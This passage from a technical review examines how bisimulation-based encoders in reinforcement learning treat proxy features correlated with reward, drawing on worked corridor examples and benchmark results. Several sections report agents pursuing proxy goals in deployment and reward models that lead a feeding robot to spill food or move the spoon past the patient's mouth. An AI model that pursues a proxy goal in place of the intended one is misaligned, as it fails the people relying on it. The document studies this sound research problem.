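Now suppose the wall matches the coin in 90% of training corridors, and all four combinations appear in the data. Going forward still gives a reward of c. This reward is 1 in both (1,0) and (1,1), so the distance between them is zero. The distance between (0,0) and (0,1) is also zero, since the reward is 0 in both. The exact metric therefore merges each pair and drops the wall.

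The wall nevertheless predicts reward well. When two binary features each equal 1 half the time, their correlation is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. So bisimulation does not keep every predictive feature.

A corrected claim has to refer to pairs of states that differ in one feature alone:

- The exact metric keeps a feature if two such states in the training support are a positive distance apart, which means that their rewards differ now or later.
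- It drops the feature if the support contains every combination of that feature with the rest of the state, and changing the feature alone never produces a positive distance.
- If no two training states differ in that feature alone, as when the coin and the wall always coincide, the metric doesn't determine whether an encoder uses it.

An exact fit preserves the differences in reward between training states. It need not preserve any particular feature that predicts those differences.

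For a trained encoder, whose loss is an average, the rate of mismatches matters. Take the wall encoder φ = w and draw two training states at random. Its squared error is

( |wᵢ − wⱼ| − |cᵢ − cⱼ| )²

The error is zero if the wall matches the coin in both states or in neither, because reversing both wall values leaves the difference between them unchanged. The error is 1 if the wall matches in exactly one state, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the expected loss is 0.18. With 99% agreement, the expected loss falls to 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198.

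An encoder that gave every state the same output would have a loss of 0.5, since half of all pairs differ in reward. Learning to detect the wall removes 64% of that loss at 90% agreement and 96% at 99%. Once the encoder detects the wall, only the remaining loss can train it to detect the coin.

That incentive is weak, but it favors the coin encoder. The blend φ = (1 − b)w + bc changes from the wall encoder to the coin encoder as b goes from 0 to 1. The loss falls all the way along this path, so no loss barrier separates the two encoders. Near b = 0, it falls at a rate of 0.36 per unit of b with 90% agreement and about 0.04 with 99%. If the coin were as easy to detect as the wall, enough training would produce the coin encoder.

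In images, the intended feature may be much harder to compute than the proxy. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse such a case for a small neural network that classifies strings of bits. The correct label is the XOR of two bits, meaning that it depends on whether they differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit matches the label in most examples. They prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. If examples where the third bit doesn't match the label are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them, even with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

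The reason is that the network soon classifies most examples confidently by the third bit, and examples it already gets right contribute little to further learning. In a simulation with 100 bits and 90% agreement, the shortcut dominated and the true signal stayed suppressed. With more counterexamples, the signal overtook it. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a growth rate for the true signal in an idealised model of a single neuron:

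2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here λ is the share of counterexamples. The rate is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01, and its first factor is also the loss of the wall encoder. The rate is for a classifier, so the exact values don't carry over to an encoder trained on distances. But the difficulty is similar, because in both cases the intended feature can reduce only the loss that the proxy doesn't remove.

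Learning the intended feature may not remove the proxy either. In the experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks retained the spurious feature after they fully learned the correct one, and used separate subnetworks for the two. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show the same. A trained encoder may therefore still represent the wall when the exact metric would drop it.

Changing the policy would also add little reward during training. An agent that goes forward whenever it sees a wall earns 0.70 on average at 90% agreement and 0.745 at 99%, out of a maximum of 0.75. If the coin and the wall never coincide in deployment, it earns 0.25, half of what it would get by never moving.

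Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels distinguishes the proxy goal from the true one. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α of reward in training. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the optimum can therefore produce such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. In their experiments with standard training, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of three environments and about 1% in the other. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to greatly improve behaviour in the coin game, so the required share evidently depends on the environment.

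### An intended feature behind a noisy sensor

So far the encoder has received c directly. Suppose instead that the agent has only a sensor reading o, which is correct about the coin's presence 80% of the time. The wall matches the coin 95% of the time, and the sensor's errors are independent of the wall's given c. The reward is still c.

The agent can combine the two clues by multiplying odds. A positive sensor reading favours a coin by 4 to 1, and a wall favours it by 19 to 1. The expected reward for going forward is the resulting probability of a coin:

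| Sensor o | Wall w | Odds of a coin | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76 to 1 | 0.987 |
| 0 | 1 | 19 to 4 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 to 19 | 0.174 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 76 | 0.013 |

When o = 1 and w = 1, removing the wall changes the expected reward by 0.81, while flipping the sensor reading changes it by 0.16. The metric keeps both clues but gives much more weight to the wall, which is the proxy. An encoder that merged observations up to 0.2 apart would group them by the wall and lose the sensor reading.

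This doesn't contradict the theorem about reward ancestors, which assumes that each observation determines the underlying state. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues warn that without this assumption, the same observation can come from states with different values. Zhang and colleagues don't address this problem explicitly in DBC, where they treat a stack of recent images as if it were the full state.

The agent is also acting correctly by the standard of its training. Going forward is worth more than staying only when the expected reward exceeds 0.5, which is the case exactly when there is a wall. The optimal policy therefore ignores the sensor and earns 0.725, whereas a policy that used only the sensor would earn 0.65. If the wall later became unrelated to the coin, the policy that ignores the sensor would drop to 0.50, and the sensor-only policy would still earn 0.65.

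More training corridors of the same kind would only make the estimates in the table more precise. A more accurate coin sensor would help. If it were right 99% of the time, the two figures would roughly swap, to 0.16 for the wall and 0.84 for the sensor. Memory could also help if the agent can take several readings with independent errors. Two positive readings give odds of 16 to 1, just short of the wall's 19 to 1, and three give 64 to 1.

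The exact figures depend on how one measures differences in reward. Applying the revised reward term of Zhang, Wang and colleagues to the uncertainty about the coin gives 0.82 for the wall and 0.18 for the sensor, so the wall's figure is still much larger.

A related failure occurs when a program learns the reward itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a patient with a spoon. When the reward model had no information about the food, it gave weight to a joint angle and to arm movements that didn't affect the true reward. A robot trained on this model moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe everything relevant. A robot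 with the same limited observations but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information caused the failure through its effect on the learned reward.

### A reward computed from the proxy by mistake

In the corridor version of the earlier case, where a designer wants coins but rewards the wall, going forward gives reward w. All four states occur in training, and the encoder receives both features without noise.

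The metric is then |wₛ − wₜ|. The states (0,1) and (1,1) merge, and so do (0,0) and (1,0), so each group contains one state with a coin and one without. No function of the representation can return c, because it would have to give both 0 and 1 for the same code. A policy that uses only this code can follow coins only to the extent that w predicts c.

Repairing this requires changing the encoder. Replacing only the policy would not work, even if the new policy trained on the correct reward. DBC also trains the encoder through its critic, but this does not help because the critic learns to predict the same mistaken reward. Bastankhah and colleagues saw a gradual version of this loss in a trained bisimulation encoder, which became much less sensitive to one coordinate of a position when the reward stopped depending on that coordinate.

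Complete coverage of the state space makes the mistake worse here. If the coin and the wall had always coincided in training, the rewards c and w would have agreed on the whole support, so the metric would have been the same for both by the general result above. The encoder might have picked up the coin by chance. When all four states occur, an encoder that fits the metric exactly cannot pick up the coin.

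Such a mistake can be hard to notice, because a reward computed from a good proxy looks right on most data. The reward model in Tien and colleagues' feeding task made this kind of mistake even though it had all the relevant information. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a decrease in the absolute distance. It therefore gave a higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head than for feeding the patient.

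This model correctly predicted 97.6% of preferences in held-out test data. But the robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward was also higher for the worse robot, at 277 against 124. A bisimulation encoder trained on such a model would keep or drop features according to the mistaken reward.

### A proxy that is a means to the reward

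A feature may differ from the goal and still belong in the representation. Let c now mean that there is a chest ahead and w that the agent holds a key, where c and w are independent. Going forward gives a reward of 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, so the reward is c × w.

With a chest ahead, losing the key changes the reward by 1, so the metric separates (1,1) from (1,0). Without a chest, the key doesn't affect the reward, so the metric merges (0,0) with (0,1). An encoder that dropped the key in every state could not distinguish a chest the agent can open from one it can't.

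Correlation with the reward is a poor guide to what the metric keeps. The metric keeps the key, which has a correlation of about 0.58, but dropped the wall at 90% agreement, where the correlation was 0.8. Even a feature with no correlation can be essential. If going forward gave a reward of 1 whenever exactly one of the two features was present, the key alone would not predict the reward, but changing it would change the reward in every state.

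In a longer game, the key would matter before the agent reached the chest. Suppose the agent can open the chest only at the next step, and γ is 0.9. The states with and without the key then give the same immediate reward, but the transport term puts them 0.9 apart in the form of the metric with weights 1 and γ. The key is a reward ancestor, and the metric rightly keeps it.

The amount of a resource can still be a proxy for the goal it serves. Suppose an agent with k keys and h chests receives one point for each chest it can open, so its reward is the smaller of k and h. If training never includes more keys than chests, the training reward always equals k. An encoder that outputs the number of keys and one that outputs the number of chests the agent can open both fit the training rewards exactly. With three keys and one chest, the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 1. Langosco and colleagues'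 agents, which trained with twice as many chests as keys, faced the same ambiguity.

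## Experiments with distractors unrelated to reward

Most experiments on bisimulation representations concern distractors, the parts of an observation that affect neither reward nor any reward-relevant variable. In a typical test, a simulated robot performs a task while an unrelated video plays behind it. The coarsest bisimulation merges any two images that differ only in the video. The experiments test how closely a trained encoder matches this bisimulation, and most do so indirectly, by measuring the reward the agent earns.

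### Circles, videos and a highway

Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots that includes a running cheetah, a walker and a finger that spins an object. They ran each task with three kinds of background: a plain one, coloured circles drifting at constant speed, and clips from a dataset of human-action videos. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

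On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing the images generally did best. With the circles added, DBC performed about the same while the other methods began to decline, and with natural video DBC did substantially better than the rest. Two of the weaker methods used DBC's architecture with a different loss, so the architecture alone does not explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with circles in the background and tested it with natural video, which it had not seen in training. They compared this agent with one that had trained on video from the start, and concluded that the encoder had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained.

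They also built a driving task in the realistic driving simulator CARLA. The agent received images from five roof cameras and had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles. Its reward was the distance it covered, minus penalties for collisions and steering. Clouds, shadows and the sun's position changed the images without affecting the reward. The table compares DBC with plain soft actor-critic (SAC) and with DeepMDP, which trains an encoder to predict the reward and its own next output but uses no bisimulation distance.

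| Average over 100 episodes | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC's final reward was 46.8% higher than that of the next best method, although DeepMDP crashed less violently. This experiment used only three seeds.

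Later tests were less favourable to DBC. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, used the Distracting Control Suite, a harder version of the same robot tasks. Their agents trained with two background videos and a moving camera, and faced 30 other videos in the test. The starting point was DrQ, a method that makes agents more robust by training them on randomly cropped images. Bertran and colleagues added either DBC's loss or a corrected version of it:

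| Average return | DrQ | DrQ with DBC | DrQ with corrected metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 311 | 132 | 735 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 229 | 207 | 270 |
| Cheetah run | 145 | 134 | 146 |
| Finger spin | 293 | 144 | 487 |
| Reacher | 613 | 410 | 574 |
| Walker | 142 | 150 | 472 |

Adding DBC's loss lowered the average return in five of the six tasks. DBC's target can give a positive distance between a state and itself. Bertran and colleagues correct this by using the same random numbers to choose both actions, so identical states get identical actions and a distance of zero. The correction led to large gains in three tasks, which suggests that the poor results came more from the way DBC estimates the metric than from the metric itself.

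### The exogenous block MDP

Luo and colleagues describe all these benchmarks with one model, the exogenous block MDP. ("Exogenous" means that the noise comes from outside the task.) Their proofs about the task-relevant state s and the noise ξ, described earlier, use the same model. The agent sees an observation, such as an image, that depends on both. The model makes three requirements:

- Each observation determines the hidden state that produced it, so the image leaves no doubt about s or ξ.
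- The two parts evolve separately. The probability of the next hidden state is p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ), so the noise affects neither the robot nor its surroundings, and neither they nor the agent's actions affect the noise.
- The reward is a function R(s, a), in which ξ does not appear.

For a video background, ξ is the current frame number, which increases by one at each step until the video restarts. For a still photograph, ξ never changes. In a third kind of benchmark, the environment draws new Gaussian noise at every step, either for each background pixel or as extra numbers alongside the robot's joint positions. The hardest variant for joint positions joins the state and the noise into one vector and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, so every number the agent receives is a mixture of the two.

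The exact metric ignores ξ, so if a trained encoder still responds to ξ, the training method has not matched the metric's definition. Luo and colleagues list several possible causes. DBC and related methods approximate an on-policy metric but use stored rewards from older policies, they rely on a learned transition model that makes errors, and they usually train the encoder on other losses as well.

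### Measuring what the encoder discards

Earlier studies mostly reported returns, which also depend on how well the agent explores and trains its policy. Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods, including DBC and MICo, with SAC and DeepMDP on 370 combinations of task and noise. Of these, 230 gave the agent joint positions and similar measurements, and 140 gave it images.

They also introduced the denoising factor, which measures the encoder directly:

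DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance the representation moves when the noise in an observation from the agent's experience is replaced but the task-relevant state stays the same. Neg is the average distance between the representations of two randomly drawn observations. A perfect encoder's representation doesn't change with the noise, so Pos is 0 and the denoising factor is 1. A factor of 0 means that changing the noise moves the representation as far, on average, as switching to another random observation.

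DBC performed worst overall of the seven methods. The best metric-learning method was SimSR on joint measurements and RAP on images (both build on MICo). SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, were also strong, though earlier work had often overlooked them. Black-and-white video, the usual distractor in earlier papers, was not much harder for them than a plain background, so a good score with it is weak evidence that an encoder has learned to filter out distractors.

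In some tasks, layer normalisation made more difference than the choice of metric. It rescales the encoder's output so that its coordinates always have the same average and spread. With it, DeepMDP's return on a difficult finger-turning task rose from 168 to 926, slightly above SimSR's 917, while DBC's return hardly changed, going from 98 to 96.

To find out what the metric loss contributes by itself, Luo and colleagues trained two encoders side by side. One belonged to an ordinary SAC agent, which acted and collected data. The other, the isolated encoder, learned from the same data using only the metric loss and had no influence on the agent. This also makes the denoising factors comparable, because the data no longer come from agents that differ in skill. (An agent that keeps returning to similar states under varying noise can get an inflated score.)

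Luo and colleagues ran this test on six tasks. The metric loss alone produced some denoising, but less than self-prediction, in which the encoder learns to predict its own next output. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. They conclude that the separate benefit of the metric loss is marginal.

The noise in these six tasks was Gaussian and drawn independently at every step, so its current value did not help predict the encoder's next output. Self-prediction, which does not use rewards, therefore did not train the encoder to keep the noise. This explains how a method without a bisimulation loss could do so well. It also means the test does not show whether rewards help an encoder discard predictable noise.

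The metric loss is also a poor guide to the quality of the encoder. *PAMD* (2026) replaces the fixed formula for distances between representations with a learned one. When the encoder was frozen and only the distance function was trained, an unrestricted neural network soon matched the bisimulation targets closely, even though the encoder had learned nothing new. A more restricted distance function could not do this unless the encoder changed too. Adding the restricted version to a DBC variant raised its return on the cheetah task from 350 to 524 with a plain background, and the modified variant kept a clear lead when colour-shifted videos played behind the robot.

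### Results from late 2026

Bisimulation methods can now do well on much harder distractors. In November 2026, Freed and colleagues tested VIBES, their method with an adversary and a noisy bottleneck, on the Distracting Control Suite. Videos played in the background, the robot's body changed colour and the camera moved. After 500,000 steps of training, they measured returns with background videos that the agent had not seen. Averaged over six tasks and five seeds, the results were:

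| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3, which reconstructs images | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

The most informative comparison is the 284-point gap between VIBES and its own reconstruction variant, because both use the same architecture. Most of this gain remains without the adversary, when VIBES still has to predict the reward and its own next latent vector, as DeepMDP does. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' findings on self-prediction. Bisimulation is still relevant, because an encoder that exactly meets both prediction goals satisfies the definition of a bisimulation. Freed and colleagues also argue that when the dynamics are deterministic and the images show the full state, the adversary's term is constant, so removing it does not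 change the best solution.

VIBES had its largest lead in a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent can influence, and so neglect a target that its actions never affect. The reward depends on the target's location, so a method that has to predict rewards must represent that location. This is relevant to intended features in general, because a designer may care about something the agent cannot move.

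They also looked at which images had similar representations. In the reaching task, an image's closest neighbours usually had different backgrounds but the same position of the arm relative to the target. Some were rotated versions of the same arrangement. The encoder had apparently merged states that differ only by a rotation, much as the exact metric merges mirror images in the symmetrical room described earlier.

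A second set of tasks, in which a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap, allowed a more exact measurement. Each episode took place in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. If an encoder ignored the scenery, about 1.1% of an image's nearest neighbours would share its scene by chance. VIBES's figure was 8.0% in the cube task and 5.6% in the tap task, so its encoder kept some information about the scenery. DreamerV3's figure was about 41% in both tasks.

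Yet DreamerV3 earned returns of 607 and 851 in these tasks, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, and neither difference was statistically significant. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters, which may have given it enough capacity to represent both the scenery and the task. An agent can therefore perform well while its encoder keeps a lot of irrelevant information. Its return is weak evidence of which features the encoder represents, including whether it represents a proxy.

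### Noise that predicts itself

Bastankhah and colleagues used a much simpler environment to show that the kind of noise matters. An agent moves through a two-dimensional maze and receives more reward the closer it is to a fixed goal. It observes its two coordinates and five noise values, which affect neither its movement nor the reward. They trained an encoder with Zhang and colleagues' code, then varied each input while keeping the others fixed and measured how much the representation changed.

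When the noise was independent from one step to the next, the representation varied far less with the noise than with the agent's position. When each noise value depended on the one before it, the encoder became much more sensitive to the noise.

Bastankhah and colleagues trace this to the learned transition model. If the noise changes slowly, its current value predicts its next value, so two observations with the same position but different noise lead to different predicted representations. The Wasserstein term in DBC's loss counts this as a real difference between their futures and keeps their representations apart.

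The coarsest bisimulation would merge the two observations, because the merging lemma from the theory section applies whether or not the noise is predictable. Once states that differ only in noise are in the same group, it doesn't matter which of them comes next. But the trained transition model predicts the encoder's current output, which may still contain the noise.

A simplified calculation shows how this slows down learning. Suppose that each noise value is ρ times the previous one plus a fresh random amount, and that the encoder stores the noise multiplied by a factor k. Take two observations with the same position, action and reward whose noise values differ by Δ. Their representations are kΔ apart. A transition model that has learned the pattern predicts that they will be ρkΔ apart at the next step, so the loss pulls their distance towards

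γρkΔ

With independent noise, ρ and the target are both 0, so the loss pushes the encoder to drop the noise at once. With ρ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the target is 94% of the current distance, so the squared error from keeping the noise is only 0.35% of the error for independent noise, a factor of (1 − γρ)².

Exact updates would still remove the noise eventually, because each round would multiply the distance by 0.94, leaving about 0.2% of it after 100 rounds. The coarsest bisimulation therefore remains the only solution of the equation, but the training signal towards it is weak, and other signals can work against it. In DBC, the transition model's prediction errors also train the encoder, and once the encoder's output contains slowly changing noise, the current noise helps to predict the next output.

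As further evidence, Bastankhah and colleagues found that the transition model's predictions varied with the noise, and that this sensitivity changed over training in the same way as the encoder's. This match is not decisive by itself, because the transition model takes the encoder's output as its input and so could pick up the noise whenever the encoder did. The comparison between the two kinds of noise is stronger evidence, because it shows that sensitivity to the noise depends on how predictable the noise is.

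Video backgrounds are also predictable, since each frame largely determines the next, but predictability does not explain how hard every distractor is. In Luo and colleagues' image tasks, independent Gaussian noise in the background was the most difficult setting, and they leave the reason as an open question. Ignoring thousands of noisy pixels around a robot is evidently a different problem from ignoring five noise values next to two coordinates.

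### Why a proxy is not a distractor

None of these benchmarks deliberately makes the distractor vary with the reward. The circles drift and the videos play regardless of what the robot does. The camera movements and body colours are unrelated to success, the indoor scenes come up at random, and the noise in the maze follows its own rule. The driving task may contain accidental correlations, because the agent drives along a fixed road where certain walls and buildings always appear just before certain bends. But the experiment did not vary the scenery and the road separately, so it cannot show how the encoder treated such cues.

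Tests with distractors unrelated to reward cannot distinguish an encoder that keeps only the causes of reward from one that keeps anything correlated with reward. Both drop an independent video, since it neither causes nor predicts reward. They would differ on the wall in the coin game, which predicts reward without causing it, so success on independent noise is no evidence about how an encoder treats a proxy.

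The exogenous block MDP doesn't strictly exclude every proxy. Its transition rule covers how the noise changes from one step to the next, but the noise can already be correlated with the task when an episode begins. Suppose the wall never gets in the agent's way. It then stays where it is, affects nothing and does not enter the reward function, so it meets the definition of noise. But it is still correlated with the coin, because the designer placed them together in every training level. The benchmarks avoid this by choosing the starting noise independently of the task.

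The corridor game from the worked examples shows how the denoising factor would score such a proxy. The coin c is the task-relevant state, the wall w is the noise, and the two always match in training. Each feature is 1 in half of the training states, so Neg, the average distance between two random training states, is 0.5 for both the coin encoder and the wall encoder.

Computing Pos requires keeping the coin and replacing the wall. If the new wall value comes from training corridors with the same coin value, nothing changes, so Pos is 0 and both encoders score a perfect 1. If the new value is drawn independently, as in Luo and colleagues' definition, the wall changes half the time. Pos then rises to 0.5 for the wall encoder and its score falls to 0, while the coin encoder still scores 1. An encoder that averages the two features scores 1/3.

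The denoising factor can therefore expose a proxy, but only if the evaluator creates states that separate it from the intended goal, such as a corridor with a wall and no coin. The evaluator must also decide beforehand that the coin is the task and the wall is the noise. Swapping these labels would give the wall encoder a score of 1 and the coin encoder 0.

One of Luo and colleagues' settings does resemble the coin game, because its training data lacked the variation introduced at test. They trained agents in front of a single unchanging photograph and then tested them with other photographs. All seven methods struggled. No two training states differed in the background alone, so the metric did not constrain how the encoder would respond to a new background. The agents lost capability, but nothing suggests that they pursued another goal, since the photograph was not a proxy for anything the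 designer wanted. Agents trained with videos coped better with new backgrounds, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the variation that a moving background provides.

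## Experiments with several training environments and correlated features

To test how an encoder treats a proxy, an experimenter has to correlate a visible feature with the task during training and then change or remove the correlation, so a video that plays regardless of the task is not enough. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2020, in the paper that linked bisimulation to reward ancestors. They trained in several environments at once and used a method from statistics to find the features whose relation to reward is the same in all of them.

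### Invariant causal prediction

The method comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It needs data on a target variable and a list of candidate causes, collected in several environments. The environments may differ in almost anything, but not in the rule by which the direct causes produce the target. The relation between the target and its full set of direct causes is then the same everywhere, whereas the relation between the target and a mere correlate usually changes. A simple version of the procedure has three steps:

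1. Label each data point with the environment it came from.
2. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, use that subset to predict the target. Reject the subset if the average or the spread of the errors differs between environments.
3. Keep only the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

In the corridor game from the worked examples, going forward pays 1 if there is a coin and 0 if not. Suppose that the wall matches the coin in 90% of corridors, that half the corridors in environment A have a coin, and that 80% of those in environment B do. The average rewards for going forward are then:

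| Subset | Environment A | Environment B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| Wall | 0.90 with a wall, 0.10 without | 0.97 with a wall, 0.31 without | Rejected |
| Coin | 1 with a coin, 0 without | 1 with a coin, 0 without | Survives |
| Coin and wall | 1 with a coin, 0 without | 1 with a coin, 0 without | Survives |

The coin is the only variable in both surviving subsets, so the method returns the coin.

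If the coin and the wall always matched, the wall alone would also predict the reward perfectly in both environments, so the method would accept both the subset with only the coin and the subset with only the wall. These two subsets have no variable in common, so the method would return nothing. An encoder must always output something, because the policy needs some input.

The method is generally conservative. If coins were equally common in A and B, the empty subset would survive and the method would again return nothing, even if the wall matched the coin much more often in A. Peters and colleagues prove that, with a valid test at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that every variable the method returns is a true cause, but they don't guarantee that it finds all the causes. With a single environment it finds none, because there is nothing to compare and the empty subset survives.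 Adding environments never shrinks the set of causes that are identifiable in principle and can enlarge it, whereas pooling environments can shrink it.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the same idea to inverse reinforcement learning. It keeps demonstrations from different settings separate because a reward learned from pooled demonstrations may depend on spurious correlations in them.

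### From the causes of reward to an encoder

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues use this to find a state abstraction. Their linear algorithm first finds the direct causes of the reward. It then looks for the variables that determine each cause's value at the next step, repeating this for each new variable until it finds no more. In CartPole, the first round should return the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the next should add the two velocities. The result is the set of reward ancestors, which gives a bisimulation by the theorem described earlier.

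This works only for small problems because the number of subsets doubles with every extra variable, so 20 variables require about a million tests per target. The algorithm also assumes linear relations. Leaving out a relevant variable does more damage here than in a statistical study. If the data are too sparse to establish that a velocity matters, the abstraction drops it and the agent may be unable to balance the pole.

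For images, they propose a neural version. All environments share one encoder, whose output z should contain only the task-relevant state. Each environment also has its own encoder for everything else. A decoder uses predictions from both to reconstruct the next image, and a reward model works from z alone. A classifier learns to identify the environment from z, while the shared encoder learns to make this impossible. Training reduces

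J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H

where J_D is the error in the next image, J_R is the error in the reward, and H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier is completely unsure. The two α's are weights.

The classifier responds to any feature that is more common in one environment than in another, including true causes, whereas invariant causal prediction compares each candidate's relation to the target across environments. In the corridor example, coins appear in 50% of corridors in A and 80% in B, while walls appear in 50% in A and 74% in B. The coin is therefore better evidence of the environment than the wall is, and the classifier term penalises it more. Only the other two terms can keep the coin in z. Lyle (2022) also notes in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that while an agent is still learning, its policy may visit different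 states in different environments, which makes the environments look different for reasons unrelated to spurious features.

### One training environment against two

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested the linear algorithm on a system of three variables:

- x₁ at the next step is x₁ plus noise.
- x₂ at the next step is x₂ plus noise.
- x₃ at the next step is x₂ plus noise.

The reward was a linear function of x₁ and x₂. A third variable, x₃, followed x₂ with a delay, so it was correlated with a cause of reward but affected nothing itself. Given data from three environments with different noise, the algorithm selected x₁ and x₂. A linear predictor trained on these two variables had no generalization error in new environments that forced x₃ to take fixed values. The error of a linear predictor trained on all three variables grew with the forced value, as it must if x₃ has any weight. For example,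 with a weight of 0.01, raising x₃ by 1,000 changes the prediction by 10.

The image experiment used the running cheetah from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each environment had its own randomly chosen background colour. The neural version trained on two colours, and the test measured its prediction error on two others. Over 10 random seeds, it had a lower error than each of these alternatives:

- The same method with one training environment did worse, and its representation appeared to include the background.
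- A model trained on the pooled data from both environments benefited from seeing two colours, but less than the full method did.
- Invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment, started with a much higher error that fell only slowly. It was also hard to tune.

The comparison between one and two environments shows the effect of variation. With one environment, the encoder still learned to support predictions of the reward and the next state, the two things a bisimulation must preserve. But the background never changed and the classifier had only one environment to choose from, so nothing in the objective penalised the encoder for keeping the background. The pooled model's results suggest that variation helps even without environment labels, and that using the labels helps more.

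However, the background colour was a distractor, not a proxy for anything the agent needed. The same was true of the camera angle, which differed between environments in a third experiment where a program learned to imitate an expert controller of the cheetah. The program's errors at a new angle grew during training under every method, but more slowly with the neural version.

### A noisy measurement and a clean copy

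The fourth experiment came closer to testing a proxy. It used a version of CartPole in which the agent first has to swing the pole upright. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 to one state measurement. They also gave the agent a noise-free copy of the same quantity, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The observation included a number that identified the environment.

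The noise makes the copy attractive because the copy is the more accurate of the two. As a simplified model, suppose the true value has a variance of 1 and the agent estimates it as

a · (noisy measurement) + b · (copy)

With only the first environment, the best choice is a = 0 and b = 1. This estimate is exact, whereas the noisy measurement alone has a squared error of 0.01. In the test, where the factor is 3, the estimate is three times the true value. With both training environments, no single b is right for both factors, so the best choice becomes a = 0.91 and b = 0.05, and the test estimate is only about 7% too large. Changing the scale of the proxy between training environments was enough to reduce b from 1 to 0.05, without any bisimulation condition.

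A neural network can correct for this variation by using the environment number to decide whether to divide the copy by 1 or by 2. This gives it a perfect reading in training but no rule for a third environment.

In the experiment, the neural version had a much smaller generalization gap (the difference between training and test performance) than either ordinary SAC trained on both environments together or SAC with invariant risk minimization applied to its critic. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues plot the gaps for 10 seeds but do not tabulate them, so their size is hard to compare with later results.

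Ordinary SAC also failed when the original measurement had no noise. The copy was then no more accurate than the original, so noise alone cannot explain the failures. An unfamiliar environment number and unusually large copy values may be enough to disturb a network that gives them any weight.

None of the alternatives in these experiments was an encoder trained on a bisimulation metric. The results support using several environments, but they don't show how DBC would have treated the clean copy.

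### Correlations that break in the test

A later experiment used a single training environment with a strong but imperfect correlation. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dunion, McInroe and colleagues gave simulated robots one of two bodies, A or B, which differed slightly in features such as limb length and therefore needed different control. In training, body A was blue and body B was green in 95% of episodes, with the colours swapped in the rest. Colour had no effect on movement, but it was an easy way to tell the bodies apart. One test reversed the correlation, so 95% of A bodies were green.

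Their method, CMID, trains each coordinate of the representation to carry no information about the other coordinates beyond what its own previous value and the previous action provide. Requiring full independence would not work, because body and colour are correlated. But neither changes during an episode, so the previous value of a body coordinate accounts for its correlation with colour, and the two can occupy separate coordinates. To enforce this conditional independence, a second network learns to distinguish real representations from ones with coordinates swapped between similar moments, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) had used the same principle for supervised learning.

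Dunion and colleagues added CMID to SVEA, a method that trains on altered images. They compared it with SVEA alone, with the image-cropping method DrQ, with CURL, which matches altered versions of the same image, and with TED, which separates features on the assumption that they are independent. The average returns immediately after the reversal, before any further training, were:

| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Finger | Hopper |
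|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 746 | 794 | 940 | 826 |
| SVEA | 233 | 461 | 634 | 686 |
| SVEA with TED | 577 | 543 | 755 | 624 |
| CURL | 262 | 286 | 386 | 306 |
| DrQ | 201 | 417 | 843 | 532 |

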